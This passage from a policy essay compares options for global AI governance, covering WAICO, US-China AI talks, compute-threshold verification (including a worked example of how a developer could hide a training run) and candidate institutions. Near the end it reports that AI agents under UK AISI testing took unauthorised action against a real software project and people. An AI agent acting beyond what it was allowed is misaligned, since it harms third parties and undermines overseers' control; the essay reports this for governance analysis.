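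WAICO is outside the UN system, though António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. WAICO has 29 founding members, fewer than the 44 countries in the OECD's Global Partnership on AI.

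WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's accounts of the agreement mention no inspections, capability thresholds or penalties. Xi's most specific offer at the launch was 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. WAICO therefore looks more like a body for sharing benefits than a regulator, but it could make a single regulator harder to create, because China now has an institution to defend and the United States is unlikely to join an organisation based in Shanghai.

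Some of the founders, however, have not chosen a side. Kazakhstan also signed the Nordic-led call in September, and Indonesia belongs to the group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima code. Both countries could later belong to a wider body.

Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to pass security assessments if their services could influence public opinion. But it may still refuse to let foreigners inspect its companies, and the 2023 initiative does not offer to allow this.

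### What the two countries have agreed with each other

Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They signed nothing on guardrails, Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The dialogue would be the first of its kind under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

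The United States and China got further in Washington in September. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments still agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that they did not publicly define an incident. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

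The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. The difference is small, but a treaty would need one definition in both languages.

Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military operations. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose a target by itself during an operation that a human had started. According to *Trump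 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Both governments are evidently willing to reduce the risk of an accident while competing for the lead in AI.

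Existing AI agreements fall far short of creating a global regulator, but the first nuclear agreements were also modest. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The two countries set up a hotline only in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Two months later they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, which left out underground tests largely because they could not agree on inspections.

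### What inspectors could check

An AI regulator would face the same problem with inspections. It could check four things, but the technology for checking some of them is much more developed than for others.

| What to check | How | How ready |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, a register of serial numbers, counts on site, and signals that show roughly where a chip is | Manufacturers have much of the data, but no international register exists |
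| Data centres | Satellite images, power connections, building permits and visits | Ready for finding large sites, but not for showing what their computers do |
| Training runs | Tamper-resistant logs, monitors on network cables, and repeating part of the calculation | Mostly research and prototypes |
| Test results | Outside experts repeat a developer's tests on the same model | In use, but usually with the developer's consent and without agreed standards |

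A global regulator would naturally start with chips, but the records of them are incomplete. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. China is also building its own chip supply, and Bessent said it had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could legally buy. A register based on American companies' sales would miss more of China's computing power every year.

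### A worked example

Suppose governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model without telling the regulator. California's frontier AI law uses the same number to define a frontier model. A company wants to exceed that threshold secretly, using chips that each carry out about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, achieves in practice.

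1. The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work by one chip, or nearly 8,000 years.
2. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.
3. To finish in a hundred days, the company therefore needs 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 8.64 million, or roughly 29,000 chips.

With cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so the whole run would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost almost $900 million. The company would have to order them, find a building, connect it to the grid and get rid of the heat. Suppliers, the electricity company and local officials would know about the site, and satellites could photograph it.

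Outsiders can detect a data centre much more easily than a training run. A site that draws 40 megawatts would stand out in a country with no AI industry, but a training run drawing that much would account for only about 4% of the power used at one of the largest American AI sites, which draw around a gigawatt. From above, a building full of chips training a secret model looks the same as one full of chips answering customers' questions.

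The company could also make the run smaller or spread it out:

- Over 400 days instead of 100, it would need only about 7,200 chips.
- Across ten sites, it would need 2,900 chips and about 4 megawatts at each, which is ordinary for a commercial data centre. Training would be slower and harder to organise.
- With chips five times as fast, it would need about 5,800 for the original hundred days.
- With better methods, it might not need 10^26 operations at all. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After two years at that rate, 3,600 chips would do.

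Better methods are the most serious problem because a developer could use them to stay below the threshold and still produce a model as dangerous as the ones the rule was meant to cover. A regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly, and each reduction would bring more companies under the rule.

### How to check without watching everything

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to detect hidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would check the fingerprints from a random sample of chips against that record. They could also repeat a short stretch of the training to confirm the record was genuine.

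Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a country has a million chips and 29,000 of them are training a secret model, each randomly chosen chip has a 97.1% chance of not being involved. The chance that none of a hundred randomly chosen chips is involved is 0.971^100, or about 5%, so checking a hundred would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding the run. But the calculation works only if the inspectors know where all the chips are and nobody can fake the fingerprints. If the company bought its 29,000 chips from smugglers, the sample would not include them.

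In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest using several independent layers of verification, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. The layers include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices, and protection for whistleblowers. They think this approach could eventually work for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attack.

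Governments could begin with limits they can already verify. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missile launchers, which satellites could count, and did not try to count warheads. An early AI agreement could similarly require countries to declare their largest data centres and allow visits. Each country would then know much more about where the others could train a dangerous model, though the agreement would not prove that nobody was doing so.

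### Enforcement against a powerful state

Even with perfect verification, the regulator would still need a way to respond to violations. A national regulator can fine a company because courts and police will enforce the fine. No international body has similar means of enforcement against the United States or China.

A great power can disable an institution without leaving it. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals court until the court stopped functioning in December 2019. A country that loses a trade case can now halt it by appealing, because the court has no judges to hear the appeal.

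Rival powers sometimes keep their agreements without a court to enforce them, because each knows that the other will stop complying if it cheats. But this works only while both prefer the limit to an arms race. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of breaking their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia did not return to compliance despite five years of complaints, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

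Reciprocity may be weaker for AI if a short lead is valuable. A government that expects its models to speed up the development of the next ones might accept an agreement's collapse in return for a few months' head start. The response to a violation would also have to be fast. In 2006, ten months passed between the nuclear agency's report on Iran and the first UN sanctions. In that time, a developer could complete three consecutive runs of the size in the example.

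A regulator could respond sooner if its members agreed on the consequences of a violation in advance. For example, they might stop supplying chips to a site as soon as its operator refused an inspection, without waiting for a vote. This could deter a company or a smaller state, but it would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, or one that controls the supply, as the United States largely does.

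### Years for a treaty, months for a model

Governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it took another four years to come into force, in 1997. The slowest growth rate the UN's scientific panel gives for AI agents' capacity for software tasks is a doubling every seven months. At that rate, their capacity would grow more than a hundredfold during a four-year negotiation.

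Countries can agree on a treaty more quickly when it requires little of them. WAICO took about a year from Li's proposal to the signing, but its founders did not have to agree on a limit for anyone's models.

Negotiators could also put the general duties in the treaty and the technical details in an annex that is easier to change. Under the Montreal Protocol, if members cannot reach consensus, they can vote by a special majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. The new limits then bind every member without further ratification. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose a similar division for AI, with a general convention followed by more specific protocols.

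This is a good answer to outdated thresholds, but it requires governments to accept in advance that others may outvote them on technical matters. That would be particularly hard for the United States, because its Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority and may not want to approve one whose limits can change later.

### Disagreement over what to regulate

Governments would also have to agree on what the regulator is for. China requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Trump administration wants American AI to be free of what it considers ideological bias. Many poorer countries care most about access to AI, and European governments want to protect privacy and prevent discrimination. A regulator with authority over all of this would have to settle politically disputed questions, such as what a chatbot may say about Taiwan.

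The disagreement is much smaller on severe risks. Xi wants AI under human control, and Bessent wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Neither China nor the United States would want a terrorist group to use a model to design a virus. A regulator could cover biological weapons, escapes from human control and large training runs, and leave political speech to national law. Developing countries might see little reason to join unless it also offered them access or training, so a regulator limited to safety may need a separate fund to provide these.

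Even a narrow mandate would lead to disputes over particular models. A model that finds software weaknesses can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief rob the bank. The country that built the model will tend to emphasise the defensive use.

### Trade and military secrets

A frontier model's weights may be worth billions of dollars and could fit on a few hard drives. The developer's training methods are valuable too. An inspector from a rival country would have strong reasons to obtain both, and a company could plausibly cite the risk of theft to avoid an inspection it feared for other reasons.

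Chemical inspectors already work with companies that have secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, if it makes a reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Members can demand a surprise inspection of another member's site, but none has ever done so. American law allows the president to refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. So a right to inspect can exist for decades without anyone testing whether a great power would honour it.

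Some AI checks might reveal less than a visit to a chemical plant. For example, inspectors could run agreed tests on a sealed computer and receive only the scores, or compare fingerprints of a model without seeing its weights. Each country could also use its own officials, as Trager and colleagues suggested. But the United States would then have to trust Chinese officials to report on Chinese companies, and verification is supposed to remove the need for that trust.

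Military AI is even harder to regulate, because the same model may write code for a company and plan operations for an army, and may do both in the same data centre. If the rules exempt military work, a government can protect a forbidden training run by calling it military, but if they cover it, inspectors may need access to some of a country's most secret buildings. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached on military decisions is hard to verify, because a satellite cannot show whether a human or software approved a strike.

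### Concentrated or captured power

A regulator that could decide who trains the most powerful models would itself be powerful. Large companies might persuade it to adopt rules that keep out smaller rivals, and governments might use it against their opponents. Authoritarian governments have already used wanted notices from Interpol, the international police organisation, to pursue critics abroad, although Interpol's constitution forbids political activity.

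Kratsios's warning about tyranny therefore deserves an answer, even though he used it to reject global governance altogether. One answer is to give the regulator few powers. It could set limits on training and check compliance without owning any models or ruling on their political content. Different people could write the rules, carry out inspections and hear appeals, and important decisions could require support from both rich and poor members. Its mandate could also expire every few years unless the members renewed it.

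These protections would slow the regulator down, which matters when a training run takes only a hundred days. Having no global regulator is also dangerous, because a few companies and two governments already make most of the important decisions about frontier models, and people in other countries can neither vote them out nor appeal. A global regulator could spread that power more widely or concentrate it further, depending on who controlled it.

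### Which obstacles would block any regulator

The need for states' consent is the only obstacle that blocks every design for a regulator with authority over all the frontier developers. Enforcement also depends on consent, because a regulator needs the continued consent of any state that nobody can force to comply. A treaty can make withdrawal more damaging or embarrassing, but it can't make the United States or China comply without their continued consent.

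The other obstacles depend on what the regulator does.

| Obstacle | Designs it would block or badly weaken | Designs it would affect less |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Limits on secret training and internal use | Tests of models on sale |
| Pace | A treaty with fixed technical limits | A treaty with annexes that members can change by vote |
| Disagreement over aims | One body for all AI | A body for a few severe risks |
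| Secrets | Foreign inspectors with free access to companies | National inspectors, or sealed tests that reveal only a result |
| Concentrated power | A body that owns models or licenses them at its discretion | A body with narrow duties and independent appeals |

Some of the designs in the right-hand column work poorly together. Tests of models on sale need little intrusive verification, but they would miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. National inspectors protect secrets but make cheating easier. A regulator strong enough to limit internal use would therefore face more of these obstacles than one that only controlled sales.

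### Would one body be better than many?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of other international bodies to consider whether a single institution would be desirable. It identifies two main advantages: a central body could have more political influence than several small ones, and it would be cheaper to take part in. The second advantage matters most to poorer countries. Barbados, for example, can send a good team to one organisation more easily than to the OECD, the UN, a summit and a network of testing institutes.

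Their main argument against centralisation is that a central body could be slow and brittle. If one of several institutions fails, the others can carry on, but a mistake in the design of a single global body affects everyone and may last for decades. A body that needs every important country may also have to weaken its rules to get them to join, much as the New Delhi Declaration did.

The three authors thought other effects of a central body could be good or bad. When there are many institutions, a government can choose whichever one suits it, a practice known as forum shopping. Rich countries did this in the 1980s when they moved negotiations on patents and copyright into trade talks, where they had more leverage. But supporters of a ban on landmines also left a deadlocked UN forum and got their treaty elsewhere. A central body could prevent powerful countries from moving negotiations to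 gain leverage, but it might also prevent others from getting around a deadlock.

Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed body for a coherent set of issues could help, but a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and wanted researchers to watch whether the institutions learned to work together. Six years later, there are more institutions, and they borrow from each other, but none can stop a dangerous training run.

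Roberts, Hine and colleagues argue in *Global AI governance* (2024) that competition between states, weak international institutions and disagreement over priorities make an ambitious new body unrealistic. They would instead strengthen existing institutions and improve coordination among them. Their view fits the record since 2023 quite well, although existing institutions cannot order the United States or China to accept inspections either.

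*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much firmer central control, with a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and track AI chips. Scher and colleagues fear that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be catastrophic for everyone. If they are right, a patchwork of rules that covers nine out of ten developers is not enough, because the tenth could cause the catastrophe.

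The disagreement is partly about which AI risks can be managed by trial and error. If one country's rules on hiring software fail, others can see what went wrong and write better ones. But after losing control of a sufficiently powerful model, people may not get a second chance. This is a strong argument for common limits on the most dangerous training runs, but not for global rules on the rest of AI. Limits on runs of 10^26 operations would affect few companies, while a global rule on hiring software could affect millions of employers.

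## How a new body would fit with the OECD, the G7 and the UN

Several institutions already assess AI or write standards for it, but no international body checks whether frontier developers follow those standards. A new body would therefore duplicate existing work on some of the five jobs but not on others.

### Who does each job now

| Job | Who does it | Where the work overlaps | What nobody does |
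|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel | Both cover frontier risks, and Yoshua Bengio helps lead both | Demand evidence from a developer on behalf of all countries |
| Set standards | The OECD, the G7, the summits, the EU and American states | Several codes ask the same developers about the same practices | Set a capability threshold that all countries accept |
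| Verify | National institutes, the EU's AI Office and private auditors | Different institutes may test the same model | Check developers in every country, including their internal models |
| Enforce | The EU and national or state governments | European and American laws cover many of the same companies | Enforce a common rule worldwide |
| Share benefits | UN bodies, the OECD's partnership and China's WAICO | Many offers of training and advice | Supply poorer countries with computing power on a large scale |

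The overlap is greatest for standards. Anthropic, for example, has to explain its safety practices under the EU's code and California's law, and has also done so for the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima questionnaire. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, which summarises an expert discussion, suggests "maps" that match the requirements of one text to those of another. A company could use them to see that following one text largely satisfies the others.

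### Does overlap help or harm?

Cihon and colleagues point out that the overlapping bodies in a regime complex can work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol, for instance, governments encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments were trying to reduce greenhouse gases under a separate climate treaty, but did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. AI bodies could conflict in the same way if one promoted open models to widen access while another asked developers to keep dangerous weights secret.

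Defenders of overlap argue that it allows experiments. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model or report an incident, so governments can learn from each other's attempts. The Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes regional forums, representing 62% of the world's economy, that adapt their AI safety approaches to local needs.

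Having several forums also gives governments a way around a veto. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. After the United States blocked it at the G7 the next year, they continued the negotiations at the OECD, which led to the Global Partnership on AI.

Critics reply that governments and companies will choose the least demanding forum. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) predicts that self-interested participants will do this. The freedom to choose also favours the powerful. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful moves from one forum to another.

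Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, treat China's organisation as "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge established rules. Of the fifteen AI institutions and agreements they compared, only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combined membership open to any state with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. Most Western-led bodies were smaller and put more weight on rights and safety. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team scored WAICO on its stated plans, before any country had signed its founding agreement, and published the scores so critics can check them.

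The choice of forum matters most when all the forums are voluntary. Meta signed the company commitments at Seoul and New Delhi, but it declined to sign the EU's code and has never answered the Hiroshima questionnaire. It must still obey the EU's AI Act when it offers a model in the EU. Companies can choose among overlapping voluntary commitments, but signing a weak one doesn't exempt them from a stricter law. Overlap would therefore do less harm if more countries set minimum legal requirements for frontier developers.

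*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the term "regime complex" describes the governance of commercial AI reasonably well, but not the strategic contest between great powers, where the main tools include controls on chip exports. If so, none of the following four arrangements would do much about a secret military project.

### An agency inside the UN system

Governments could create an AI agency by treaty and link it to the UN. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) called the institution that the September call asked UN members to explore "UN-backed". Member states would probably pay annual dues and elect a board, which would choose a director. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If the agency used the same scale and neither country joined, the other members would have to replace about two-fifths of its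 funding.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the obvious precedent for a formal link to the UN. The agreement between them took effect in November 1957, according to the text published by the IAEA. The agency must report to the General Assembly at each regular session, and to the Security Council when its work raises questions for the Council. It must also tell both bodies about any state that breaks its safeguards obligations.

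But the *1957 Agreement Governing the Relationship* between the United Nations and the IAEA allows either organisation to withhold information if passing it on would betray the confidence of a member or another source. An AI agency would need a similar clause, since no developer would willingly share the details of a dangerous model if 193 governments could read them.

The UN would gain the most from this arrangement. Its scientific panel could advise the agency, and the agency's annual conference could replace the Global Dialogue, which has no authorised session after 3–4 May 2027. The OECD would keep its research and its definition of AI but might hand over its work on incidents. The G7 would lose its lead in writing codes for developers, although its members would probably have seats on the board.

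The disadvantage is that the agency's members might be able to agree on very little. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

### A club that others can join later

A smaller group could write the rules first and admit other countries when they meet its conditions. In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts, The Canadian Press reported.

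Companies may also be more willing to accept oversight than before. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have backed the idea without working out the details.

The founding governments would appoint the club's leaders and pay its costs. Trade talks show the advantage of starting small. Cihon and colleagues cite a 26% tariff cut that 19 countries negotiated in eight months in 1947. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The original trade club grew into the World Trade Organization, but this took almost half a century.

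Whether the club could grow would depend largely on its conditions for joining. A requirement to share democratic values would exclude China under its present political system. If members only had to test frontier models and report incidents, China could join later without anyone having to approve of its politics, though the founders would still need a way to check what it reported.

The G7 would keep most of its influence, because its members would probably be among the founders. The OECD could host the club's staff, as it does for the money-laundering task force. The UN would lose the most, because most of its members would have no say in the original rules, even if they were promised membership later.

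### A small board that coordinates existing bodies

Canada's proposed technology stability board, which The Canadian Press also calls a "global AI safety board", would probably fit this description. If it worked like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), governments would send senior officials, who would choose a chair and divide the work among existing institutions.

Funding a new AI board could be a problem. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, hosts and funds the Financial Stability Board (FSB). AI has no comparable institution, so governments would have to pay the AI board's costs themselves or persuade an organisation such as the OECD to host it.

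The FSB's August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors shows how such a board could report to governments. Andrew Bailey wrote in the letter that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). He warned that increasingly autonomous systems could exploit weak cybersecurity and spread disruption through the financial system (PYMNTS, *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*).

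Bailey's letter went to people who can instruct banks and their regulators. But the day after Fitzgerald's report, the United States urged the G20's commerce ministers to avoid new rules for AI. An AI board could likewise warn the right ministers without getting them to act.

The OECD and the G7 would keep their own texts, although the board might press them to remove contradictions. The OECD already has a seat on the FSB, so an AI board could give seats to both the OECD and the UN. Most UN members would still have no seat of their own. The FSB consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups, which is better than leaving them out but does not give them a vote.

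### Firmer links and no new body

Governments could also keep the institutions they have and connect them better. This would require no new appointments, and most of the money could come from existing budgets. Participants in the discussion summarised by Brookings favoured building on existing work. They saw the OECD's principles and definition as close to a universal "anchor" for other rules, but warned that treating too many texts as anchors would make the idea useless. They also wanted common terms for incidents, including a distinction between a near miss and a failure.

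Someone would still have to check whether the links between institutions worked. Cihon and colleagues suggested that the OECD or the UN regularly review whether institutions contradict each other, work together and fill gaps. The non-profit Partnership on AI has taken on a related job, promising in *Building Momentum* to track progress on the commitments made at every summit. It can publish what it finds but can't make a government or a company answer its questions.

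Better links between the OECD, the G7 and the UN would probably be the easiest arrangement to agree on, because all three would keep their present roles. This could also spare companies a good deal of duplicate paperwork. But none of these institutions can inspect developers, and better links would not give them that power.

### One incident under three systems

In July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorised action against a real software project and real people.

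Probably no current AI law required the institute to tell anyone about the event. Britain has no such law for frontier models. California's law applies to developers, not to a foreign government's testers, and it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, so the event was probably a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definitions.

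According to its *Incident Report*, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to alert the users involved. AISI also contacted others who were affected and published an account of what happened. The account does not mention notifying any international body.

The institute was well placed to compare incidents because the agents involved ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. It searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour and compared the event with one that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic studied its own models' incidents and made an initial eight-week agreement with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. The institute also planned to have METR review its incident, so the closest thing to a common investigator was a non-profit that took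 part by invitation.

Nobody could have required a response from everyone involved. The institute could change its own tests, and began tightening agents' internet access and adding live monitoring, but it could not order either company to alter a model. The American government had more influence over the companies but none over a British laboratory. The European Commission could fine developers from 2 August but had no authority over the British government's tests.

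A UN agency could have handled the case differently, if Britain and the United States had both joined and its treaty covered near misses at government laboratories as well as at companies:

1. Britain would report the event by a fixed deadline, including the fact that its testers had deliberately given the agents internet access.
2. The agency would compare it with reports from the United States, and keep sensitive details confidential.
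3. Its board would ask both governments to tighten the rules for testing agents and to report back.
4. If either refused, the board could refer the matter to the Security Council, where both have a veto.

If the United States had stayed out, the agency would have had a full report from Britain but only what the American companies chose to publish.

Under a small board, the institute would tell the board's staff, who would warn the other members' institutes. The board would recommend minimum controls for tests, and members would later review whether each country had adopted them. The board could not compel anyone, but governments might share an embarrassing mistake more readily with a small group of fellow testers than with an agency that could report them to the Security Council.

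A board might also act sooner. OpenAI disclosed its incident four days before the British institute's agents began to misbehave, and the institute admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI's disclosure was public, but someone still needed to turn it into advice for other laboratories, such as restricting internet access until they had live monitoring. Four days is very little time, but a board's staff could send such a warning without waiting for a meeting. A UN agency could do the same if its treaty allowed staff to issue warnings on their own authority.
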